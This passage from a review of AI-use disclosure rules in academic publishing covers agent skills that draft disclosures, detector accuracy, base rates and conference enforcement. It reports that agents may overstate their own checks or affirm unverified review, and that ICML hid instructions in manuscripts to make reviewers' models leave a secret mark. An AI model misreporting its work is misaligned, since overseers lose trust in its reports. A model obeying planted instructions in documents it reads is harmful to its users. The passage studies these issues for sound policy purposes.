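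The participants were slightly more comfortable with the edited DAISY statements than with their own (8.0 against 6.7 out of 10), but the difference was not statistically significant. Fifteen preferred the edited version, nine their unaided statement and seven the unedited output, which one participant thought sounded like a robot. Several would have preferred their usual chatbot to write the statement. Ahmetoglu and colleagues caution that a chatbot has no independent access to a project's history, so it can write a fluent account of help it has no record of. They recommend that authors decide what to report before using a model to word it.

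### Agents that apply a policy

An agent may have more information for preparing a disclosure than a chatbot, because it can read a project's files. It also has more to report. AI Usage Cards' *AI agent conference* points out that an agent may search for papers, edit files, run code and draft sections over several steps, which is harder to describe than a round of language editing. Developers now publish instruction sets, often called skills, that tell coding agents such as Claude Code how to prepare a disclosure.

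The *submission-disclosures* skill on SkillsCat gives the agent roughly these steps:

1. Read any stored profile of the journal, then check the current policy on the journal's own site and record the address and date.
2. Interview the author about tools and tasks, or infer them from project files and session logs, and establish what people did themselves.
3. Draft the AI statement, along with statements on contributions, conflicts of interest and data.
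4. Search the manuscript for existing disclosures and report contradictions without overwriting anything.

If an author tells the agent that no AI was used but the project's records contradict this, the agent must stop and "never produce a false 'no AI' statement." But an earlier passage has it skip the AI statement and merely mention that the logs may contradict the author. An agent that followed the earlier passage would finish the package without an AI statement. At a journal such as AATS's, where omitting the statement implies that there is nothing to disclose, this would have nearly the same effect as a false denial.

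The refusal also depends on evidence in the project folder, so the agent may find no contradiction if the author used a chatbot in a browser. The skill's wording on checks is riskier because the agent is instructed to affirm that the authors verified all AI-assisted output, with no guidance on what to write if they checked only some of it. It is unclear whether the skill's general warning against boilerplate that overclaims would prevent a false affirmation.

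Wu's *Academic Research Skills for Claude Code* is a much larger set and can draft a whole paper. Wu's *學術寫作不該是一個人的事*, a post on the project's development, dates the disclosure mode to 9 April 2026. A contributor later added nine medical-publishing policies, questions about the facts each one requires, and fail-closed output. SkillsCat's *Academic Paper*, a copy of the instructions from August 2026, lists the possible results for a venue as "required", "action only", "not required" and "unknown". "Action only" presumably covers venues where authors must do something, such as tick a box, but need not add a statement. The agent can also halt with a status giving the reason. It must load a separate protocol before writing and may not substitute a generic statement.

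This design is better than one that always produces text, because "unknown" is often the correct answer. However, the rule applies only when someone runs the disclosure mode on its own. The normal mode for writing a full paper adds a generic AI statement, so a researcher could see the statement at the end of the paper and not realise that nobody had matched it to the venue's rules.

K-Dense's (2026) scientific-writing skill is more cautious. It forbids the agent to "generate a disclosure from assumptions" and requires it to mark missing facts as missing. Its templates contain placeholders that a checking program rejects, and only the accountable authors may mark a manuscript as ready. The placeholder check is ordinary code that behaves the same way every time, whereas an instruction to stop works only if the model follows it. However, the program can't verify that an entry is true, so an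 invented version number would still pass.

None of the three developers reports testing how reliably agents follow the disclosure instructions. Wu describes the rules of the wider pipeline as a "protocol the agents follow, not runtime guarantees". Wu does report testing another rule, which tells agents to check claims only against the cited version of a source, and they followed it in all six trial sessions. A developer could easily run a similar test of disclosure by planting evidence of AI use in 50 sample projects, having the user deny it each time, and counting how often the agent stops.

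### One manuscript at four venues

The use record for the rewritten draft and the analysis code must now meet four rules. We assume that the paper suits each venue, contains no mathematical theory, and involved no other AI use.

ICLR 2027 requires disclosure of the script because it removes incomplete records, which counts as cleaning data. If the regression is the paper's method, the script also implements that method. ICLR only recommends disclosing the rewriting.

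**NeurIPS 2026** exempts the rewriting as editing help. A script for an ordinary regression probably counts as basic code assistance, and the chatbot is hardly an important, original or non-standard part of the method, so the authors probably need no statement. If the code did something unusual, they would describe the chatbot's role with the experimental setup.

**Nature Portfolio.** According to AI Usage Cards' *How to disclose Claude use in academic writing*, authors should document language model use in the Methods or another suitable section, but need not declare AI-assisted copy editing of human-written text. The code therefore goes in the Methods, while the rewriting appears to be exempt if readability changes still count as copy editing under the publisher's revised policy.

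The chatbot rewrote sentences throughout two sections, which goes well beyond a basic grammar check. Elsevier requires the authors to declare this rewriting in a separate section, which AI Usage Cards places before the references, and to describe the code in the Methods.

| Venue | Rewritten draft | Analysis code | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Recommended | Required | Separate section and submission form |
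| NeurIPS 2026 | Exempt | Probably exempt | None, or experimental setup |
| Nature Portfolio | Apparently exempt | Required | Methods |
| Elsevier | Required | Required | Declaration and Methods |

From the same record, the authors could write this declaration for Elsevier:

> We used ExampleChat 4 to rewrite the introduction and discussion for readability. The first author compared each paragraph with our draft and restored the original wording of one claim that the tool had strengthened. We take full responsibility for the content.

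For the Methods section at either Elsevier or Nature Portfolio, they could write:

> ExampleChat 4 wrote the script that removes incomplete records and fits the regression. The second author refitted the regression in other software and obtained the same estimates.

At ICLR, the authors would list cleaning data and implementing methods as tasks done with AI, then account for each of the other ten required tasks. They could reuse the sentence about refitting the regression and leave out the product name if it might reveal who they are.

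The answers depend on small details in the record. If the script only drew the plots, ICLR would recommend disclosure instead of requiring it. If the chatbot had drafted the discussion from notes, Nature Portfolio's exemption for copy editing would not apply, because no person would have written the first version. An entry reading "ChatGPT, editing and code" would not include either detail.

Software also has to detect when it has no rule for a venue. The venue list in Academic Research Skills includes ICLR, NeurIPS, Nature and one Elsevier title, *The Lancet*, but not Elsevier's general policy. For another Elsevier journal, the tool's disclosure mode should return "unknown" rather than apply *The Lancet*'s rule.

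### How a precise statement can still be wrong

Suppose a co-author of the same paper also had a chatbot in a browser interpret the main result and told nobody. The use record would have no entry for it, so software filling in ICLR's template would list interpreting results among the tasks done without AI. The omission would become a specific false claim, and the detail elsewhere in the statement would make it more believable. Each co-author should confirm the list before submission. Automatic logging would catch some omissions, but Ahmetoglu and colleagues warn that it raises surveillance and privacy problems, and it would still miss AI use on a personal phone.

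Boilerplate is most often a problem in the sentence about human checks, because software can add "the authors reviewed all output" to any statement even if nobody has entered information about checks. A fail-closed tool would generate that sentence only from a completed check field. If the field for the analysis code were empty, the tool would prompt the user to enter who had tested the code and how, and would accept "nobody" as an answer.

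An outdated rule can make a disclosure statement wrong even when the record of AI use is complete and accurate. A tool still using ICLR's 2026 policy would require the authors to disclose the rewriting, which does little harm, but would not prompt them to account for the 12 required tasks. The tool should stop if its stored policy is for a different year than the submission. For a journal, it has to open the current policy page.

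The hardest case is an agent that describes its own work. It may no longer have access to the early part of a long session, and it has to judge whether its own changes were substantive. It may also report its own checks as if they were conclusive. Wu published the records of a March 2026 pipeline run that used an older version of the software. After three rounds of integrity checks, a separate audit still found problems in 21 of the final paper's 68 references. A disclosure based on the pipeline's reports could have described the three rounds truthfully and still led readers to trust the references too much.

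It is safer for the agent to log each action as it happens, with the files it changed and the commands it ran, and for a person to fill in the check field. The person has to leave the field empty if they haven't checked anything.

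## Checking a manuscript against the rule

A venue can check whether a disclosure statement is present and complete, whether it agrees with the other evidence, and whether it is true. Software can settle most questions of completeness. It can also find disagreements, though a person has to judge what they mean. People nearly always have to judge whether a statement is true, and they often lack the evidence to decide.

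### Completeness, agreement and truth

Disclosure statements are easiest to check for completeness when every paper must include one in a known form. At ICLR 2027, software can find the mandatory section and check whether it accounts for all 12 tasks that require disclosure. Authors may adapt the template, so a person should read any statement that fails this check.

ICLR's organisers can check whether the disclosure section in the paper matches the submission form. If only the form mentions translation, the two don't match, but the authors may have updated one and forgotten the other. A venue may also have the references, the version history, the authors' replies to reviewers and a score from a detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. A leftover "Sure, here is your paragraph" in a paper whose authors declared no AI use is much harder to explain as an honest mistake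 than a mismatch between the paper and the form.

A statement can pass both checks and still be false, for example if it omits that a model interpreted the results. Authors occasionally admit what they did. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes a reply to reviewers at SODA 2027, an algorithms conference, in which the authors confirmed that they had never read their paper and that language models had generated all of it.

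More often, someone has to question the authors. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, a co-editor-in-chief of Transactions on Machine Learning Research, invited authors to discuss ten submissions due for desk rejection. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he discussed seven of them with their authors. He asked about the problem they had studied, their notation and their claimed results, and for three papers the authors could not answer these basic questions. The journal rejected all ten submissions.

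Shah chose papers that were already heading for rejection, so the experiment doesn't show how common such authors are. It also tested whether authors understood their papers, not whether they disclosed AI use honestly. Someone could hide a model's work and still explain the paper well, or report it fully and be unable to explain anything. But an interview does check whether authors can answer for their paper, which no form can do. Interviews would be hard to repeat for a conference with thousands of submissions.

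### Why a detector answers a different question

A detector estimates where the wording came from, but to apply a policy, an editor needs to know whether the authors were allowed to use the model as they did and whether they made the required disclosures.

Suppose a model drafts a results section from the researcher's notes, and a detector correctly gives it a high score. The section broke the rules at AAAI-26. ICB accepts it if the authors drew the conclusions and disclosed the drafting, and ICLR 2027 doesn't require them to disclose the drafting. The score is the same in all three cases. If a model instead interpreted the results and the researcher wrote the section unaided, the score should be low, but ICLR requires disclosure.

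Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give a similar example from peer review. One reviewer writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which most venues that allow polishing would accept. Another pastes a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot but writes the whole review without help. The detector rates the first review as more likely to be AI-generated, although only the second reviewer has broken the rules. A more accurate detector would not help, because it would still measure AI use in the review's text rather than compliance with the rules.

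They accept that detecting the origin of text is the right approach when the rule simply bans AI-generated content. The 2026 NeurIPS position-paper track had a rule fairly close to this.

### Making the policy an input

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that a check should take the policy as one of its inputs. They write it as

D(x, d, t, ρ, π, e) → r

where x is the text, d the domain (such as academic publishing), t the task, ρ the person's role, π the policy for that combination, and e any evidence beyond the text. The output r is a report on compliance, with its uncertainty and the evidence that was missing. The machine-readable specification they want venues to write would supply π.

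The check then compares two hypotheses:

- **H₀:** the text came from a workflow that the policy permits.
- **H₁:** the text came from a workflow that the policy prohibits.

For a rule on disclosure, it makes sense to count the disclosure as part of the workflow. At ICB, the workflow would fall under H₀ if an author drafts a section with a model and discloses that, and under H₁ if the author doesn't disclose it.

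This makes the false positive rate the share of compliant manuscripts that the check wrongly flags. At a venue that permits polishing, many compliant manuscripts will contain polished text, so a vendor's error rate on text written without AI applies only to venues that ban AI entirely. A venue should choose the rate it will tolerate before it sees any cases, and that rate should be lower if a flag can lead to a desk rejection than if it only prompts somebody to read the paper.

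A venue could instead estimate the probability of a violation given all the evidence, which requires an assumption about how common violations are. In Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia's sample report, the probability of prohibited drafting is 0.38, with a warning that the estimate is weak for reviews under 300 words. An accused person can dispute the assumption or point out that the review had only 200 words, whereas a bare score of 0.87 gives them nothing specific to rebut. The report can also conclude that there is not enough evidence, which is often right for a short text with no record of the writing process.

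How much the check has to infer depends on the evidence, which Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia divide into four levels:

| Level | Evidence | What it might establish about a results section |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | The text alone | The wording resembles a model's |
| E₁ | The text and a structured disclosure | The wording fits, or does not fit, the use that the authors reported |
| E₂ | The text with provenance data and records from approved tools | A particular tool produced a particular passage |
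| E₃ | A substantially observed workflow | Who wrote the first version, and what changed afterwards |

The venue has to guess the workflow from the prose at E₀, but can mostly look it up by E₃.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a way to measure how much each level of evidence helps. They would start from the same human drafts or notes, produce compliant and non-compliant versions by fixed recipes, and run the check with different amounts of evidence. Researchers could rerun the recipes when a new model appears and relabel the results when a policy changes. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia expect workflow evidence to distinguish the compliant versions from the non-compliant ones much better than text alone, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

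### How many flags are justified

Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent authors than guilty ones. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a venue with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant submissions.

If 5% of the submissions break the rule, there are 1,000 violations and the detector flags 800 of them. It also flags 1% of the 19,000 compliant papers, which is 190, so about four flags in five are justified. If only 1% break the rule, the detector flags 160 of the 200 violations and 198 of the 19,800 compliant papers, so most of the authors it flags did nothing wrong. Raising the false positive rate to 5% makes this far worse:

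| Violation rate | False positive rate | Justified flags | False flags | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| 1% | 5% | 160 | 990 | 14% |

The last row is slightly unfair, because a venue that loosened its threshold would normally catch more violations too. But there are only 200 violations, so even catching all of them would leave 990 false flags and 200 justified ones.

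In general, with violation rate p, detection rate T and false positive rate F, the justified share is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

This equals one half when p = F / (T + F), which is 0.01 / 0.81 ≈ 1.2% for the detector above. When the violation rate is lower than that, most flags are false.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia call violations rare, but that was probably not true everywhere in 2026. NeurIPS found that 28.2% of submissions to its position-paper track had every part of their text flagged. If 20% of the imaginary venue's submissions broke the rule, its detector would produce 3,200 correct flags and 160 false ones. At venues that permit AI text, its prevalence is a poor guide to violations. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a scan of ICLR 2026 found 9% of submissions were more than half AI text, but ICLR allowed such text if authors disclosed it.

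If the violation rate rises from 1% to 20%, the number of false flags at a 1% false positive rate falls only from 198 to 160. A flag is then much more likely to be correct, but a compliant author still has a 1% chance of receiving one.

### How accurate current detectors are

The leading commercial detectors now rarely mislabel scholarly prose from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, and it labelled one as AI-generated. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any.

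The share of AI-generated text that detectors catch varies far more. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models reduce each abstract to key points and write a new abstract from them, which is close to drafting a section from notes. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's abstracts as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. It missed 45.2% in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. Two authors who broke the same rule in the same way could therefore have very different chances of being caught. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, and its successor may do better.

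Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the abstracts from each of 18 of 20 newer versions, but they caught 26.6% of those from GPT-5 and 3.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer. Running 23 detectors side by side, one for each version, caught nearly everything but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. At the imaginary venue with 1% violations, that would mean about 2,360 false flags. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend that venues re-verify a detector after every model release, on older models as well as the new one.

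Detectors generally weaken on text that someone has reworded.

Edited text is the hardest case for venues that permit editing. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions of older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The model was free to change more than grammar, so its edits are closer to our rewritten paragraph than to a grammar correction, although Karr and colleagues treat them as a stand-in for permitted editing. When NeurIPS tried proofreading and light copy-editing on ten short texts, Pangram flagged none.

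Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, told models to polish human-written peer reviews while preserving their meaning and structure. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI and GPTZero labelled 3.4%, up from 0% and 1% before polishing. These studies used different instructions and definitions of a flag, so their results can't be combined into one error rate for edited text. But they suggest that the rate depends heavily on how much the model rewrote.

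The 3.1% can't be applied directly to whole papers, because it comes from short reviews that Pangram mostly judged as a single passage, or "window", and a paper has many windows. If errors in 20 windows were independent, the chance of at least ten being wrong would be less than one in a billion. But Saha and colleagues point out that the errors may not be independent, because an author's style runs through the whole paper. If that style causes one error, it may cause errors on every page.

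The evidence on fields and on non-native writers is weaker:

- **Fields.** Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues left unedited, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Nobody knows which authors had used AI. Theologians may use it more, or the detector may react to their vocabulary, since scores rose with the share of long and academic words.
- **Non-native writers, older tests.** *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recalls a 2023 study in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites later work in which all the tested detectors were highly sensitive to the writer's level of English.
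- **Non-native manuscripts.** Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing company. On those written before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing by a person raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and cut another's from 16.7% to 7.6%.

Park and colleagues used one threshold for every detector, which probably explains some of the extreme rates. They did not include native writers for comparison or test any commercial products. Their study shows that style alone can change a detector's score, but not whether Pangram is unfair to non-native researchers. A venue that relies on Pangram should measure its false positive rate separately for these researchers, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend for reviewers.

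### Enforcement at conferences

The clearest case of enforcement by detector is the 178 desk rejections from the 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS. The chairs had Pangram divide each paper into windows of about 100 words, and a paper's score was the share of windows that it flagged. They then applied several thresholds:

| Score | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Desk rejection, normally without appeal | 77 |
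| At least 80% | Several solo papers, at least one of them above the threshold, or an author with another desk rejection | The same | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | The same | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Evidence required to avoid rejection | 123 |

To limit false positives, the chairs chose shorter windows than Pangram's default, which cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also ran Pangram at its default setting on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT, and none reached 50%. This is reassuring, but a false positive rate of nearly 2% could still produce no errors in 159 papers.

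The 50% threshold is the hardest to defend. It was the lowest threshold, and it applied to authors who declared "none". A false "none" is a good reason for suspicion, but authors who truly used no AI would also declare none. Any flag against them would be a mistake, and they had no ordinary right of appeal.

ICLR used detectors more cautiously in 2026. Its organisers scanned all submissions and passed those with a high proportion of AI text to area chairs, who still had to find concrete evidence. A program helped find invented references by extracting each paper's references and searching for them in databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. The organisers desk-rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references and let authors appeal.

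ACL found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged the references, and people confirmed that the cited work did not exist. The chairs rejected the papers regardless of whether a model or a person had invented the references. The society's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

Invented references are much easier to act on than undisclosed AI use, because anyone can look for the cited work without knowing how the authors wrote the paper. But checking references is a limited substitute for checking disclosure, since it will pass an author who hid a model's work but checked every reference, and fail one who disclosed everything but missed a bad reference.

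People also disagree about the right penalty for an invented reference, especially after publication. In the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) discusses whether conferences should retract papers with invented references or let authors correct them. She reports that an independent analysis found at least one such reference in each of 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. A correction seems enough if the argument stands without the reference, but retraction is easier to justify if the paper depends on it.

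Compliance with rules for reviewers has been checked using more direct evidence. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports 497 desk rejections of papers linked to reviewers who broke the rules on AI. Saha and colleagues explain that the organisers had hidden instructions in the manuscripts that would make a model leave a secret mark in the review. Such a mark is evidence that someone gave the manuscript to a model, which is much closer to the prohibited act than a writing style is.

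Kretschmer reviewed 42 papers for SODA 2027 and judged at least 12 to be poor and heavily AI-written. The call for papers had a vague disclosure requirement, and authors who ignored it rarely faced discipline.

### Enforcement at journals

Journals usually handle papers one at a time and in private, so outsiders see less of what they do. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three recent requests to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosure statements were missing or incomplete. Munger wrote to the editors, who all declined to act on the disclosure, and some said they could not. Munger had identified the AI text by reading it, which is weak grounds for a sanction but reason enough to ask the authors about it.

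The written rules do give editors stronger powers. BJPS may retract a paper if it later finds undeclared AI use. According to Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, COPE made undisclosed use grounds for retraction in August 2025. Retraction would be a strange response to undeclared use of AI to correct grammar, because the findings are no less reliable. Publishing the missing statement as a correction would give readers the information they lacked.

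Journals also disagree about whether to use detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno note that *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. BJPS forbids referees and editors to put manuscripts into any AI tool, including Pangram, which it names, because this would share confidential work with an outside company. NeurIPS dealt with that concern through an agreement that Pangram would keep no data.

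### Graduated responses and appeal

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want venues to respond in steps, each requiring stronger evidence than the last. The table applies their steps to authors and gives an example of what might justify each one.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| No action | The detector's score fits the editing that the authors disclosed |
| Request for clarification | The paper and the submission form disagree |
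| Request for a structured disclosure | The authors confirm a use that their statement omits |
| Integrity review by people | The authors deny drafting with a model, but their version history suggests it |
| Sanction | The reviewers confirm a violation after hearing the authors |

A detector's report could start this process but could never justify a sanction on its own. The venue would decide in advance what false positive rate to tolerate at each step. It would also decide what to show the accused, how long they have to reply and who hears the appeal.

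By this standard, ICLR's treatment of invented references was sound. NeurIPS did worse with the 77 papers it rejected on the score alone, even if the threshold was conservative. Its procedure for the other 123 was closer to the proposal. Those authors had until 15 June to provide a version history that marked the paper before AI edits, just after the largest AI edits, and in its final form. They had to show that the model had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

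Such evidence is intrusive. A version history exposes false starts, private comments and unfinished ideas, and a keystroke log would be worse. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a venue that logs keystrokes to catch violations has replaced one failure of governance with another, and they would treat the loss of privacy as a limit on what a venue may collect. For reviewers, they propose a tool that the venue approves and logs, so that the venue need not monitor anyone's own computer. This suits authors less well, because they may work on a paper for a year before choosing a venue. For them, a short structured disclosure, with a version history supplied only on request, is probably the least intrusive arrangement that still gives an editor something to check.

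This approach would also require researchers to collect drafts, prompts and logs to calibrate the checks, venues to provide staff to read the evidence, and authors to keep it. The NeurIPS chairs reply that authors who use AI extensively should take on this burden, because otherwise it falls on the reviewers. That is fair to authors who did use it extensively, but harsh on someone who wrote every word in an offline editor, was falsely flagged and has no history to show. NeurIPS said it might consider equivalent evidence, and an interview like Shah's would be a sensible option.

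Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia answer the objection about effort differently. They concede that their approach is harder than running a detector, but argue that a detector's score doesn't give the venue a finding it can defend. A venue with clear disclosures and a fair appeal could enforce its rule even with a weak detector. It also need not investigate everyone. If 358 of 20,000 papers are flagged, only their authors would have to produce anything.

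Authors also need to know beforehand how a venue will use their declarations. If they suspect admitting AI use invites an investigation, they will admit less. At NeurIPS, declaring some use protected authors from the 50% threshold, but the chairs published the thresholds only when they announced the rejections.

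## What authors disclose in practice

Researchers have studied how authors respond to disclosure rules by counting disclosure statements in large collections of papers, since checks on single manuscripts can't show what authors do in general. Their figures range from 0.1% to 64%. Much of this variation comes from which papers they examined, when, and how they searched.

### AI-assisted writing in 5.2 million papers

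The lowest figure comes from He and Bu, who also found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy. To see whether these policies affected how authors write, they estimated how much AI-assisted writing there was in the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers published between January 2021 and June 2025.

Their main method works on groups of abstracts. It treats the adjectives in a group as a mixture of two known patterns, one from human writing and one from AI writing:

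observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

α is the estimated AI share. Suppose "intricate" makes up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 6 in 1,000 in AI abstracts. If it makes up 2 in 1,000 in a journal group's abstracts, α is 0.2. Other adjectives will give slightly different values, so the method picks the α that makes all the observed counts most likely.

The estimated share rose sharply from 2023, most of all in the physical sciences, in journals with more open access and among authors in non-English-speaking countries. Three other methods, including one that counted how often 110 words typical of AI appeared, showed a similar rise.

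He and Bu then compared monthly growth in journals with and without a policy. The average logarithmic growth rate was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). They also found no significant differences within fields, groups of countries or levels of open access.

This does not show that the growth rates were equal. At the average rates of roughly 4% and 6% a month, AI-assisted writing would grow about 3.5-fold and 5.9-fold over 30 months. The test used only one figure per month for each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. But the averages depend heavily on the starting month, when there was little AI text to measure, so the gap between them may not be real. He and Bu's chart, in which the two groups rise almost in parallel, is better evidence of similar growth than the p-value.

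### What the comparison can show about cause

Even identical growth would not show that the policies had failed, because nearly all of them allow AI and require disclosure. An author who uses a model and reports it has complied, but still adds to the estimated AI share. Authors might even use AI more under a disclosure rule, because they take the rule to mean that AI use is legitimate. He and Bu also merged the few outright bans with the other policies for the comparison.

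The estimate also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, so it might barely change if a journal's rule led authors to stop drafting with a model and only polish with it.

Another difficulty is that He and Bu knew which journals had a policy in January 2025, but not when each had adopted it. A paper from 2023 may therefore count as published under a policy that did not yet exist. Journals also chose whether to adopt a policy, and if those receiving the most AI-written papers acted first, their policies could have reduced AI use and still left it no lower than at other journals. He and Bu acknowledge the missing dates and caution that their results do not necessarily mean the policies are ineffective, although they chose a stronger title, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*.

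A better design would compare each journal before and after it adopted a policy, using journals that had not yet adopted one as a control group. It would also measure disclosure, which most policies require.

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on submissions and reviews at ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Detections in reviews fell in the last quarter of 2023, after the journals banned reviewers from using generative AI, and then started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but the counts they give, 46 and 34, differ by about a quarter. With counts this small, the fall could be chance, but it is visible in the quarterly figures and an annual average would have hidden it.

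### 76 disclosures among 75,172 papers

He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023, for disclosures of AI help with writing. A program searched for the names of AI tools and for phrases such as "assisted by" near AI terms, and a language model then classified each passage as a disclosure or not. Only 76 papers, about 0.1% of those published since 2023, contained a disclosure in the methods or acknowledgements. The quarterly rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, when the estimated AI share was still about 40 times as high.

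Some journals had no policy, and others exempted the light editing that probably accounts for part of the estimate, so the ratio of 40 to 1 does not mean that 39 in 40 authors broke a rule.

The makeup of the sample also lowers the disclosure rate. More than half of the 75,172 papers date from 2023, when hardly anyone disclosed, and only 6% date from 2025. Journals with more than three-quarters of their articles open access supplied two-thirds of the full texts but only about a quarter of the papers in the original collection. The search may also have missed some statements, because its pattern for a separate AI section only matches headings where "AI" or "LLM" comes before "declaration". It would miss "Declaration of generative AI use", for example.

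Two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. This is roughly what we would expect if policies made no difference to disclosure, but the sample is too small to establish that. A better comparison would use the share of all papers that appeared in journals with a policy.

In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) used a more representative sample of 12,866 engineering articles, including subscription articles, and weighted it to match the literature. No article from before 2023 disclosed AI help with its text, but 1.1% did in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

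Disclosure rates varied widely by publisher. In 2025, 7.0% of the sampled Elsevier articles had a disclosure statement, compared with 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley, and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar attributes Elsevier's higher rate to its request for a separate declaration in the manuscript. This is plausible and fits the DAISY study, where authors reported more when each item had its own box. However, one of the three phrases Cokyasar searched for was the standard declaration "during the preparation of this work the authors used", so the search probably found template statements more reliably than those in an author's own words.

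Even a 7% disclosure rate is low given how much the prose has changed. Thirty-one words associated with language models appeared in 2025 engineering abstracts about twice as often as expected from their earlier trend.

### What computer scientists want disclosed

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi, August 2026) compares the disclosures researchers want with those authors write. It first reviews 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 of which had a disclosure policy. Of those 35 policies, 29 borrowed closely from a professional society. Even among conferences on AI, only 7 of 13 had a policy.

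Mohapatra and Pruthi then asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it is to disclose AI use in each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (need not be disclosed) to 5 (always needed). Participants rated every task under three conditions:

- **Assumed involvement:** the question did not mention how much the human author did.
- **High involvement:** the author contributes most of the work and checks the AI's output closely.
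- **Low involvement:** the AI contributes most of the work and the author checks it loosely.

A statistical model separated the effects of task and involvement from some people's tendency to give higher ratings throughout. The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed". Low involvement raised ratings by 0.49 points and high involvement lowered them by 0.44.

The effect varied by stage of research. In data analysis, low involvement raised the median rating by one point, while high involvement lowered it by less than half a point. The pattern was reversed for generating ideas and designing research. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that people worry about errors in loosely supervised analysis, while for ideas they are reassured that a person stayed in charge.

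The participants were 27 years old on average. Seventy had at most three years of research experience, and about half had reviewed papers for less than a year. Senior editors might well give different ratings. Opinions also varied widely within the group, so a venue that followed the average ratings would still disappoint many of its authors.

### What the statements contain

Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to extract statements disclosing AI use from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They found statements in 12,577 ICLR papers (64%) and 1,290 EMNLP papers (40%). The model's extractions matched human judgments perfectly on a test set of 100 papers, but it was a little less reliable at labelling the tasks AI was used for.

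Authors mostly disclosed the tasks that survey participants cared least about:

| Task | Mean rating | ICLR 2026 statements | EMNLP 2025 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate synthetic data sets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translate a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Create or edit code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Edit for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Far more people edit with a model than generate data with one, so editing would top the list even if everyone disclosed everything. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that authors hid the important uses. The extraction method also contributed to it. For ICLR, Mohapatra and Pruthi told the extraction model to ignore mentions of AI in the methods, experiments or results, where a careful author would describe synthetic data. To measure concealment, they would need to know how many authors had used AI for each task.

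In the survey, 71% of participants wanted authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements. This is clearer evidence of a gap between what participants wanted and what authors disclosed, because any author could have accepted responsibility. While 62% of participants wanted to know about human oversight, fewer than half wanted the name of the model, which many journals require. Nearly half of the ICLR statements listed tasks that authors had done without AI, the detail participants wanted least.

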